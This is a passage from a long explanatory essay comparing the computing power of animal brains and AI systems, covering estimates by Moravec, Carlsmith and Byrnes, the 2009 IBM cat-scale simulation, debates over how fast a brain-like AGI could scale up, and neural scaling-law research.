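He gives no figures for animals. If a cat's neurons are as active and as well connected as a person's, a cat needs about a seventieth as much computation as a human, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s on his central figure, and a honeybee needs about 10^10. But his main range for humans spans a factor of 10,000, far more than the difference between a cat and a human. A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s has roughly the computing power of a cat if a human brain takes 10^17, but a hundred times that of a person if a human brain takes 10^13.

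### Compute over a lifetime

Moravec and Carlsmith estimate running compute. The online argument for a common scaling trend in brains and AI systems, published in 2022, uses training compute instead. Its formula is:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations a brain or network performs per second, T is the number of seconds it spends learning, and P is the total. The claim is that P largely determines how capable the best systems are, as long as they learn efficiently and have enough memory for the data they receive. For the cat, the calculation goes like this:

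1. A cat has 1.2 × 10^9 neurons. At an assumed 1,000 synapses each, it has 1.2 × 10^12 synapses.
2. Each synapse performs up to 100 operations per second, so the brain performs 1.2 × 10^14.
3. A cat matures in about 2 × 10^7 seconds, or nearly eight months.
4. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which the argument rounds to 2 × 10^21.

The other main entries come from the same method:

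| Animal | Operations per second | Time spent learning | Lifetime operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^11 | 10^6 seconds (12 days) | 10^17 |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^7 seconds (8 months) | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^14 | 10^8 seconds (3 years) | 2 × 10^22 |
| Human | 10^16 | 10^9 seconds (32 years) | 10^25 |

The ranking looks right, with the raven above the cat, but most of the raven's lead comes from taking five times as long to mature. It has less than twice as many neurons as the cat.

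The learning period assigned to each species is also partly a matter of choice. The calculation stops at maturity for the cat, at eight months, and at around thirty years for the human. But a cat keeps learning after maturity, and by the age of ten its brain has performed about 4 × 10^22 operations, twice the raven's total. A human baby of eight months has performed 2 × 10^23, ten times the raven's total, and can't plan for tomorrow's tool use. A defender of the argument could reply that the formula assumes memory and experience grow together, whereas a baby has a huge memory with little in it yet, and an old cat may have no room for what more experience could teach it. But in that case ability depends on brain size as well as lifetime compute.

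Lifetime compute also leaves out what an animal inherits. Moravec points out that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify the connections of every one of its neurons. The human genome can't do this, because it has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. A bee emerges from its cell with much of its behaviour already wired in, so its twelve days of learning may add little. According to the 2022 argument, evolution accounts for most of what the smallest brains can do, but a genome can store very little compared with a large brain.

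The argument counts against the small-AGI view in one respect. It holds that generality and performance each require their own compute, because an efficient general system often needs many specialist networks. More lifetime compute would then allow a wider range of tasks as well as harder ones. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of 17 brains, parts of brains and AI systems, ranked mostly by intuition. Most of the AI systems were specialists that could not be compared directly.

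### How far is it from cat to human?

The choice of measure changes the size of the gap more than most errors in the data would:

| Measure | Cat | Human | Human divided by cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, in the 2021 story | 32 trillion | 100 trillion | 3 |
| Brain mass | 30 grams | 1,500 grams | 50 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 250 million | 16 billion | 64 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 1.2 billion | 86 billion | 72 |
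| Synapses, in the 2022 argument | 1.2 trillion | 200 trillion | 170 |
| Lifetime operations | 2 × 10^21 | 10^25 | 5,000 |

The 5,000-fold gap comes mainly from multiplying two much smaller ones. The human brain performs about 80 times as many operations per second as the cat's, and the human learns for 50 times as long. (At 100 operations a second, 200 trillion synapses would give 2 × 10^16, but the argument uses a round 10^16.)

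The gap in running compute, a factor of roughly 50 to 170, is the more natural one to use for the claim that compute sets the level of a general intelligence. A machine with a hundredth of a human's running compute would have roughly as much as a cat's brain. If training compute matters too, that machine would need both a hundred times more hardware and about 50 times as long a training period to reach human level.

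The 2021 story has the smallest gap, probably because its synapse figure is wrong. It gives a cat's brain 32 trillion synapses, 27 times as many as the 2022 argument does. Nobody has counted a cat's synapses one by one, so both figures come from multiplying a number of neurons by a guess at the synapses per neuron, or from something similar. If the story were right, nothing much smaller than a third of a human brain could be general, which is a far stronger claim than it seems when the limit is described as the size of a cat's brain.

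### GPT-3 as a mouse and as more than a raven

The 2021 story treats one parameter as equivalent to one synapse. By this rule, OpenAI's first GPT model (117 million parameters) is comparable to an ant, GPT-2 (1.5 billion) to a bee, and GPT-3 (175 billion) to a mouse. The mouse comparison is about right, since a mouse brain's 71 million neurons would have 71 billion synapses at 1,000 per neuron.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 15 times as many operations as a raven's brain performs in a lifetime and 150 times as many as a cat's, but only about one-thirtieth of a human's. Although GPT-3 is a mouse-sized network, a mouse's brain, at 100 operations per synapse per second, would need more than 1,300 years to perform as many operations as its training took.

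The compute needed to run a model gives a third answer. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s to produce ten tokens a second, which is half the estimate for a mouse brain. So saying that an AI system has reached the scale of some animal means very little without naming the measure.

One participant in the 2021 exchange argued that people should count compute instead of parameters, because it had become possible to build models with more parameters than anyone could afford to train, and untrained parameters do nothing. The story's cat-sized example, ZeRO-Infinity, for instance, was software for training very large networks, not a trained network with 32 trillion parameters. The participant also mentioned designs in which a network generates more parameters while it runs, so the total depends on what one counts. Mixture-of-experts models can also reach very high parameter counts with little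 compute, without being as capable as those counts suggest.

Parameters and synapses also store different amounts of information. In the 2022 argument, a synapse stores about five bits and a GPT-3 parameter stores 16. GPT-3 has a seventh as many parameters as a cat has synapses, but by these figures it stores nearly half as many bits. But a synapse can change both quickly and slowly in response to experience, while a trained model's parameters normally stay fixed during use.

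Compute is a better unit, but it depends on a guess about how many operations to count for each synapse. The 2022 argument uses 100 a second because that is about the fastest a synapse can work, but it gives the average firing rate as only about one a second. Counting one operation per spike would cut every animal's total by a factor of 100. The gaps between animals would stay the same, but the human total would fall to 10^23, below GPT-3's. The comparison between animals and machines could therefore be off by a factor of 100 even if all the neuron counts are exact.

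### A simulation the size of a cat's cortex

In 2009, IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. According to Modha (2009), who led the work, it had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. That is over six times as many neurons as a cat's cortex has by more recent counts. The simulation ran 83 times slower than real time on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors, 144 terabytes of memory and a speed of 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

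Running the simulation in real time would have taken up to 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 40 times Carlsmith's central figure for an entire human brain. That is up to 4,800 operations per second for each synapse, compared with 100 in the 2022 argument. Modha's team estimated that a human-sized version would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Estimates for simulating a brain's parts can be a thousand times higher than estimates for matching its abilities.

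The simulation produced waves of activity that resembled recordings from real brains, but it did nothing that a cat does. Modha said that the simulated cat did not chase the simulated rat, and explained that neuroscientists did not know how to wire up a mind. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he kept correcting journalists who called it a cat brain instead of a cat-scale simulation.

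Henry Markram, who led a rival project called Blue Brain, protested in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports that he called the announcement a hoax and a publicity stunt. Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) reproduces his technical complaint that IBM had used "point neurons", which have no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell. He said this left out 99.999% of the brain, and that people had been running such simulations for decades.

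Markram was right that nobody had simulated a cat's brain, but more detail would not necessarily have made the simulation behave like a cat. His own models had branching neurons and ion channels, yet according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the activity in both groups' simulations looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour. Neither simulation had senses or a way to move, and both lacked regions such as the cerebellum. Neither group had found a way to make a network of that size learn to do what a cat does.

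The same problem exists for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, where hardware can't be the obstacle. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020, Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations, and that a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main reason. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, the worm needs about 0.3 MIPS. The original Apple Macintosh, released in 1984, had 0.5 MIPS.

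## Could human-level intelligence run on one home computer?

If hardware isn't what stops people from simulating a worm, it may not be what stops them from building a human-level mind either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or more.

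He defines human level as the ability to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a high standard. He also assumes that people have spent three years making such a system efficient since learning how to build it, so the first working system could need far more computing power.

### One operation per signal

Byrnes treats the brain as an upper bound. If a brain can do von Neumann's work with a certain amount of computation, a good enough program should need no more. His estimate goes like this:

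1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each one receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second.
2. One FLOP is enough to work out the effect of each signal, so the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.
3. A program that uses the brain's learning method directly, without simulating neurons, might need 100 times less.
4. Leaving out abilities an AGI doesn't need, such as smell, might save another factor of two.

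He settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can do 8.3 × 10^13.

The first two steps use the low end of Carlsmith's range, which runs up to 10^17. Byrnes rejects Carlsmith's higher count of 10^15 synapses. He traces it partly to an unexplained number in a talk by Henry Markram and partly to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He allows only one FLOP per signal because, in one model he finds plausible, the branches of a cortical neuron do little more than simple logic, such as checking whether several signals arrived together.

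Without the third step, the card would fall 17% short if the requirement were 10^14 FLOP/s, and would have eight times the speed it needs if the requirement were 10^13. Most of the safety margin therefore comes from the factor of 100, which Byrnes admits he doesn't justify. He offers analogies instead, such as a laptop that can multiply two numbers directly or, orders of magnitude more slowly, by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them.

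In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate the console perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC. Imperfect imitations that played the same games had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Going by clock speed alone, perfect imitation required a PC about 120 times as fast.

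These examples make a large saving in compute believable. But the programmers who wrote the imitations that needed less compute knew what the console was supposed to do, and they still needed special fixes for some games. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the cortex yet. Byrnes can assume it because he is asking what hardware an AGI would need after someone has worked out how to build it.

### Ten gigabytes or a hundred

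A fast card is no use if the mind's knowledge doesn't fit on it. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes (GB), by comparing it with GPT-3:

1. GPT-3 could probably be compressed to about 100 GB without losing much.
2. It knows perhaps 100 times as much as any one person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on, so a person's share of that kind of knowledge takes about 1 GB.
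3. Roughly a tenth of the cortex stores that kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex stores about 10 GB.

As a check, Byrnes calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which seems to him rather a lot. This figure is near the low end of the range of estimates Turing reported in 1950, and about 10,000 times less than Moravec's figure of one byte per synapse. It also implies that the brain uses 1,000 synapses for each bit it stores. Byrnes suggests that this is because synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

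In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 GB, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the books would take up around 3 GB if Peek stored whole words efficiently. The total could be much higher, because Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress.

The change matters more for the gaming PC than Byrnes suggests. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory (he had assumed a card with 16 GB), so 10 GB of knowledge fits easily, but 100 GB would fill more than four cards. The card reads its own memory at about 1,000 GB a second, so it could go through 10 GB 100 times a second. If it had room for 100 GB, it could go through that ten times a second. A PC can keep what doesn't fit in its ordinary memory, but the card reads that far more slowly.

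This may not rule out human-level intelligence on a PC, because people don't seem to search their whole memory with every thought. In Byrnes's example, Bob looks at a painting and doesn't notice that it resembles a drawing Alice once made of him. When she mentions the drawing, he sees the resemblance at once, so he had the memory but hadn't recalled it. If most knowledge is dormant like this, a PC could keep it in slower memory and fetch it when needed.

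Byrnes also conceded that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. He thinks this explains why engineers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. If he is right, a finished mind could be much smaller than the one that did the learning. But he expects a real AGI to keep learning while it runs, so it couldn't discard all the extra capacity.

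### One card or a thousand

Byrnes lists the ways in which he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, in roughly this order of likelihood:

- Researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and make up for it with brute force.
- There may be problems that he, or everyone, has failed to think of.
- His argument about memory may be confused, and an AGI may need 10 to 100 terabytes (TB), as it would if every synapse counted.
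- Researchers may find a needlessly complicated method and fail to work out which part of it matters. He thinks this unlikely to last, since somebody would probably simplify it within three years.

The third doubt comes partly from Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware and read a draft of the essay. He thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, more because of memory than speed. He apparently also wrote a long reply below the essay, which gives an estimate of about 100 cards for running one.

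The reply accepts 10^14 signals a second but denies that a graphics card can process them efficiently. A card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers. A neuron connects to only a small fraction of the neurons near it, so most of the grid would be zeros and most of the card's work would be wasted. Including the multiplications by zero, the reply arrives at 10^17 FLOP/s. A card that skipped the zeros would have to fetch about one byte from memory for each signal, or 10^14 bytes a second. The RTX 4090 can fetch only 10^12, which gives the figure of 100 cards.

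Even 100 cards would have only 2.4 TB between them. The table shows how many would be needed just to hold a mind of each size:

| What has to fit | Size | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate of 2023 | 10 GB | 1 |
| His limit of 2024 | 100 GB | 5 |
| 100 trillion synapses at one byte each | 100 TB | about 4,200 |

The dispute is mainly about whether a machine has to store every synapse. Cannell argues that compressing the information in them would make it slower to use. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but the computer has to run the entire network to look up a single point. A table of points takes more space but gives the answer much faster. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because they reduce the calculation it has to do.

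Byrnes answers that in that case the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He compares the language areas of the cortex, a tenth of the whole, working for 0.3 seconds (3 × 10^12 FLOP) with one pass through GPT-3 to produce a token and another to learn from it (3 × 10^11 FLOP in total). By his figures, GPT-3 is ten times more efficient. But at two FLOP per parameter, the first pass alone takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, and the reply puts both passes at about 8 × 10^11, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of four. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s instead of 10^14, the advantage disappears. The comparison is too rough to settle the matter, and it assumes the two are doing about equally useful thinking.

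Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, also thinks memory is the bottleneck. He counts 68 trillion connections at one byte each and estimates that a brain-sized system would need 960 data-centre cards and cost about $50 million. Byrnes asks why anyone should expect to need 68 TB when existing networks recognise images, produce speech and control robots with a tiny fraction of that. The engineer partly agrees, suggesting that a mind made of many specialised networks could load only the ones it needs for its current task. Such a mind could fit on much less hardware, but it would have to pause whenever it changed tasks.

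Existing neural networks are good evidence that particular skills don't need a byte of memory for every synapse, but weaker evidence about a system's ability to learn new things as it encounters them, which Byrnes thinks these networks lack.

### Other estimates, from a 1982 chip upwards

Byrnes quotes a much more extreme claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could probably write a program that achieved human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if people eventually did this on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

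Byrnes found no written justification for this, but he found an objection. A machine that watches video has to perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second contains more than nine million pixels a second, while a 286 ran at only about 6 to 12 million cycles a second. A 286 was therefore too slow for sharp eyesight, but a general intelligence could work through text alone.

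Byrnes's own objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects the world is too complicated for anyone to get by on so little knowledge. The chip is also probably too slow to work things out each time instead of remembering them. Home computers in 1995 usually had no more than 16 megabytes of working memory, though their disks held more.

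Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2018 that a mind no more intelligent than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might outdo people at both. He cited chess, where a program much smaller than an insect's brain beats every human. Byrnes finds this plausible, since a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. The comparison holds for size but may not hold for compute, because such a network uses each parameter many times for a single position, and the program may examine thousands of positions before it moves.

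If Christiano is right, a mind's level depends on what it is designed for as well as on its compute. A mind with only as much compute as a crow's brain, but designed for science, could be above human level at research, even though a crow is far below it. But such a mind might also be narrow, like a chess program, and science draws on a much wider range of skills than chess.

At the other extreme, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s when Byrnes wrote. It came from 108 forecasters, who were estimating what a human-level AGI would need five years after somebody first demonstrated one. In terms of speed alone, the estimates compare as follows:

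| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 1.2 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 12 |
| The reply to Byrnes, counting zeros | 10^17 | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median, January 2023 | 3 × 10^17 | 3,600 |

Byrnes guesses that the forecasters assumed AGI would be a bigger version of existing systems, with no important new methods. He suggests they may also have had an easier target in mind, since he thinks a very large language model might pass the Metaculus test without coming close to von Neumann's ability. The only specific argument he found there for such a high figure was that evolution should have brought neurons close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. He replies that a nerve fibre spends energy just moving a signal from one place to another, which involves no calculation.

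### The cost of an upbringing

The estimates so far cover only running a mind that is already trained. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has put the same ratio for AI, training compute to a year of running, at several hundred million. Byrnes notes that the two ratios differ by a factor of about ten million and says he has no great explanation for it.

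Byrnes takes Karnofsky's number to be a projection to future systems, so part of the gap comes from extrapolation. Training GPT-3 took only about 3,000 times as much compute as running it for a year at ten tokens a second. That ratio is still 150 times the human figure.

One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman among others, is that people die too soon. A common rule for using training compute efficiently is to give a language model about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. By that rule, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take six million years to read at ten tokens a second. A human brain would then be a very large network with very little training. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the explanation. People's skills often stop improving long before they die, and the rule comes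 from language models, which learn differently from the cortex.

The reply to Byrnes gives a related explanation. An animal can add synapses easily but has little experience to learn from, while a language model has plenty of text but little memory on the chip. Each therefore uses more of what it can get easily. The reply estimates that the language areas of the brain learn from nearly 1,000 times less text than GPT-3 did.

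If the human ratio also holds for a brain-like AGI, training one would take little compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that it would take 1,000 times less than large language models took in 2022. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10^22. An RTX 4090 running at its listed speed would need more than seven years for that. Byrnes thinks one card might finish in many months, but that would require lower-precision arithmetic or less compute than he guesses. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s can do about 10^22 low-precision operations in two weeks, which is roughly consistent with his estimate.

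A commenter asked why anyone should count one lifetime of learning but leave out the far greater trial and error of evolution. Another answered that evolution was extremely inefficient, so its total is a poor guide to what engineers would need. The first commenter pointed out that evolution also had much more data than one lifetime provides. Byrnes thinks the useful part of what evolution built in is modest, because the design has to fit into a fairly small genome. He also thinks a small team could find it by trial and error. His low training figure depends on these two views at least as much as on his count of synapses.

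### When the only thing missing is the method

If Byrnes is even roughly right, people have had the hardware for human-level AGI in their homes since at least 2023, and when AGI arrives depends on when somebody discovers how to build it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that this will take "probably 5–25 years" but doesn't claim to know. He expects the method to be a new kind of learning algorithm modelled on the cortex, because he doesn't think language models will ever be able to do things like found and run a large company without human help.

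A simple method for running human-level intelligence on a home computer could have gone undiscovered, even though it would be worth a lot of money. Byrnes admits that valuable breakthroughs are rarely available for years before anyone makes them, but he gives some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, may also turn out to be short, even though a million-dollar prize for it has gone unclaimed for years. Still, each year that cheap hardware is available and nobody finds the method is some evidence that the method is hard to find or that the hardware isn't enough.

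The hardware overhang, the stock of chips that new software could use immediately, also affects what happens after the discovery. Byrnes thinks there may already be enough chips in the world to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs at human speed. Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have argued that developing AGI sooner would be safer because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes answers that it is already enormous, so hurrying would gain very little. Having ten times as many chips would still make some difference, since they could run ten times as many copies on the first day.

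He also expects the rise past human level to be fast. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work, over zero to two years, to reach superintelligence. Developers could easily give the system more neurons, run it faster or copy it on existing hardware. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which was hard to bring to the level of a skilled human but easy to take far beyond it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes the more extreme version of this idea, known as "foom", in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within days or hours.

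On this view, people would benefit little from the years of warning that a small AGI might seem to offer. An early version of the new method might well perform at the level of a cat or a crow. But language models can already do so much that Byrnes expects hardly anyone to pay attention to the new method until it can do things language models can't, and by then it would be nearly finished.

### Would a weaker version come first?

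The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues, in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, that people would notice a new method while it still needed large clusters of chips. The first version of a new method is usually inefficient. It might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, so it would first be useful on the largest clusters. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make progress smoother.

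He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. Computers took many years to go from ordinary to champion level at chess and Go, and he estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

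Past progress gives a rough idea of how long an inefficient version might last. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes's follow-up, opens with three estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every six to eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take five to seven years, or possibly less if AI systems helped with the research. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argued that these gains come from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, so they aren't a guide to a brain-like system.

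Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to language models helped more at larger scales of compute. A discovery of that kind would favour whoever had the biggest cluster, and might look unimpressive on a gaming PC. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI will very likely still use neural networks, so the new method might not differ much from current ones. If it shares most of its design with language models, the companies that already train them would be well placed to adopt it early.

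Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements, since every step in its evolution had to be useful. Researchers who had found only some of these improvements should therefore have a system that partly works. A third commenter replies that this doesn't follow for people who copy a finished design. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of simpler engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place.

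## How does ability rise with compute in AI systems?

Researchers have trained the same kind of network many times with different amounts of compute and compared the results. They have done this with existing learning methods, since nobody can yet run a brain-like one at several sizes. If compute sets the level of a general system, ability should rise with compute while the range of tasks stays the same.

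### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the average penalty for giving the right token too low a probability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls by about the same percentage each time the model, the amount of text or the training compute grows tenfold. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's width and depth made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should train a very large model on fairly little text and stop early.

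This advice was wrong about how much text to use. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that developers should double the amount of training text when they double a model's size. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with as much compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to a model's level, which is a problem for the 2021 story, since it matches parameters to synapses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the newer advice and notes that Kaplan and colleagues left some parameters out of their count.

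Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and however much it read. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the constants didn't fit them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had then rounded its results. The faulty constants implied that a model should read about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had read 20. The corrected formula, which agrees with the figure of 20, is:

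L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP in total. The loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. With ten times the compute, the developer can make both the model and the training text about 3.16 times as large. The last two terms then fall to 0.239 and 0.233, and the loss falls to 2.29. The table continues the calculation for two more steps. Its last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the right token.

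| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 8.0% |
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 2.29 | 10.1% |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 32 billion | 630 billion | 2.03 | 13.2% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so successive reductions shrink from 0.24 to 0.16 to 0.11. Even an infinitely large model trained on infinite text would assign the correct next token a probability of only about 16%, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.

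The formula also predicts a limit on what a small model can do. Even with unlimited text, the billion-parameter model's loss would not fall below 2.17, slightly worse than that of a ten-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. This limit eases gradually as models grow, and the formula includes no minimum size at which ability begins.

The general shape of the scaling curve is more reliable than its constants. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that differences in set-up and curve fitting can significantly change the results.

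### Why loss is not a level of intelligence

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting names and punctuation. In a page-long calculation, a single digit may decide whether the answer is right, but it barely affects the average loss.

How fast loss falls also depends on the text. For models limited by the amount of data, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted this rate from two properties of the text: how quickly the connection between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how much each extra bit of context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions closely matched experiments on a collection of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. A scaling law measured on simple stories therefore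 depends partly on those stories, and can't by itself place a model between a cat and a human.

Test scores are closer than loss to what people mean by ability, but they don't follow loss very closely. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain looked at GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, even though loss was falling over several orders of magnitude of compute below that level. Above it, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points per tenfold increase, though with much more scatter.

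### One method at many budgets

The clearest evidence that the same method can reach very different levels comes from games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The board can be any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the compute. His smallest network had one layer with one neuron, and his largest had eight layers of 1,024. He rated them with Elo, the system used for chess players, and found the following:

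- On a given board, ten times the training compute adds about 500 Elo points, until play is perfect. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games.
- Perfect play takes seven times as much compute for each extra row and column. A 9 × 9 board therefore takes about 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board.
- Ten times as much training can replace about 15 times as much searching during play, until there is almost no search left to replace.

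Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key idea, but it didn't. He noticed that the two-thirds figure would also result from a much simpler contest, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. More compute may similarly give a Hex player more strategies to draw from, with no single insight that matters, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found the same steady improvement in Connect Four and Pentago.

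As the small-AGI view predicts, the same learning method can produce a hopeless Hex player or a perfect one, depending on how much compute it gets. But the range of tasks never changed, since every system played only Hex. A given amount of compute also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability, since the amount that produces perfect play on a small board produces only a beginner on a large one.

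Many tasks have no measure of skill like the Elo rating. In the video game StarPilot, a player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Reaching a score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more, so the score can jump when skill has hardly changed. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) therefore replaced the score with the least compute that any network of the same family needs to reach it. (Reinforcement learning means learning from reward by trial and error.) They tested simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and labelling handwritten digits. In all of them, performance measured this way followed a power law in network size and amount of practice.

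This measure is itself an amount of compute, so it can't show that ability rises smoothly with compute. Hilton and colleagues also had an independent measure in two games, a skill rating in Dota 2 and the ratio of failures to successes in the other, which gives better evidence. Roughly the same law held with both measures, though it broke down for the best Dota 2 players.

The tasks needed very different amounts of training. To use compute most efficiently, a network learning to play Dota 2 needs about 2,000 times as much training as one of the same size learning to label digits. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the delay between an action and its reward explains much of this difference. When they lengthened the delay in the digit task, the training needed rose roughly in proportion.

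They also compared their networks with people, and crudely estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match what an infinitely large network of their design would learn from 100 to 1,000 times as much play. The comparison is not quite fair, because people start with useful knowledge about the world. But if the estimate is even roughly right, making this kind of network bigger would never make it learn as quickly as a person. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, that would be a serious weakness, however well the network eventually played.

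Developers can now forecast some of these results. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted performance in StarPilot and in Craftax, a harder survival game, for training runs up to 100 times larger than those they had measured. They then used the forecasts to set a new record in Craftax.

### Does range need scale too?

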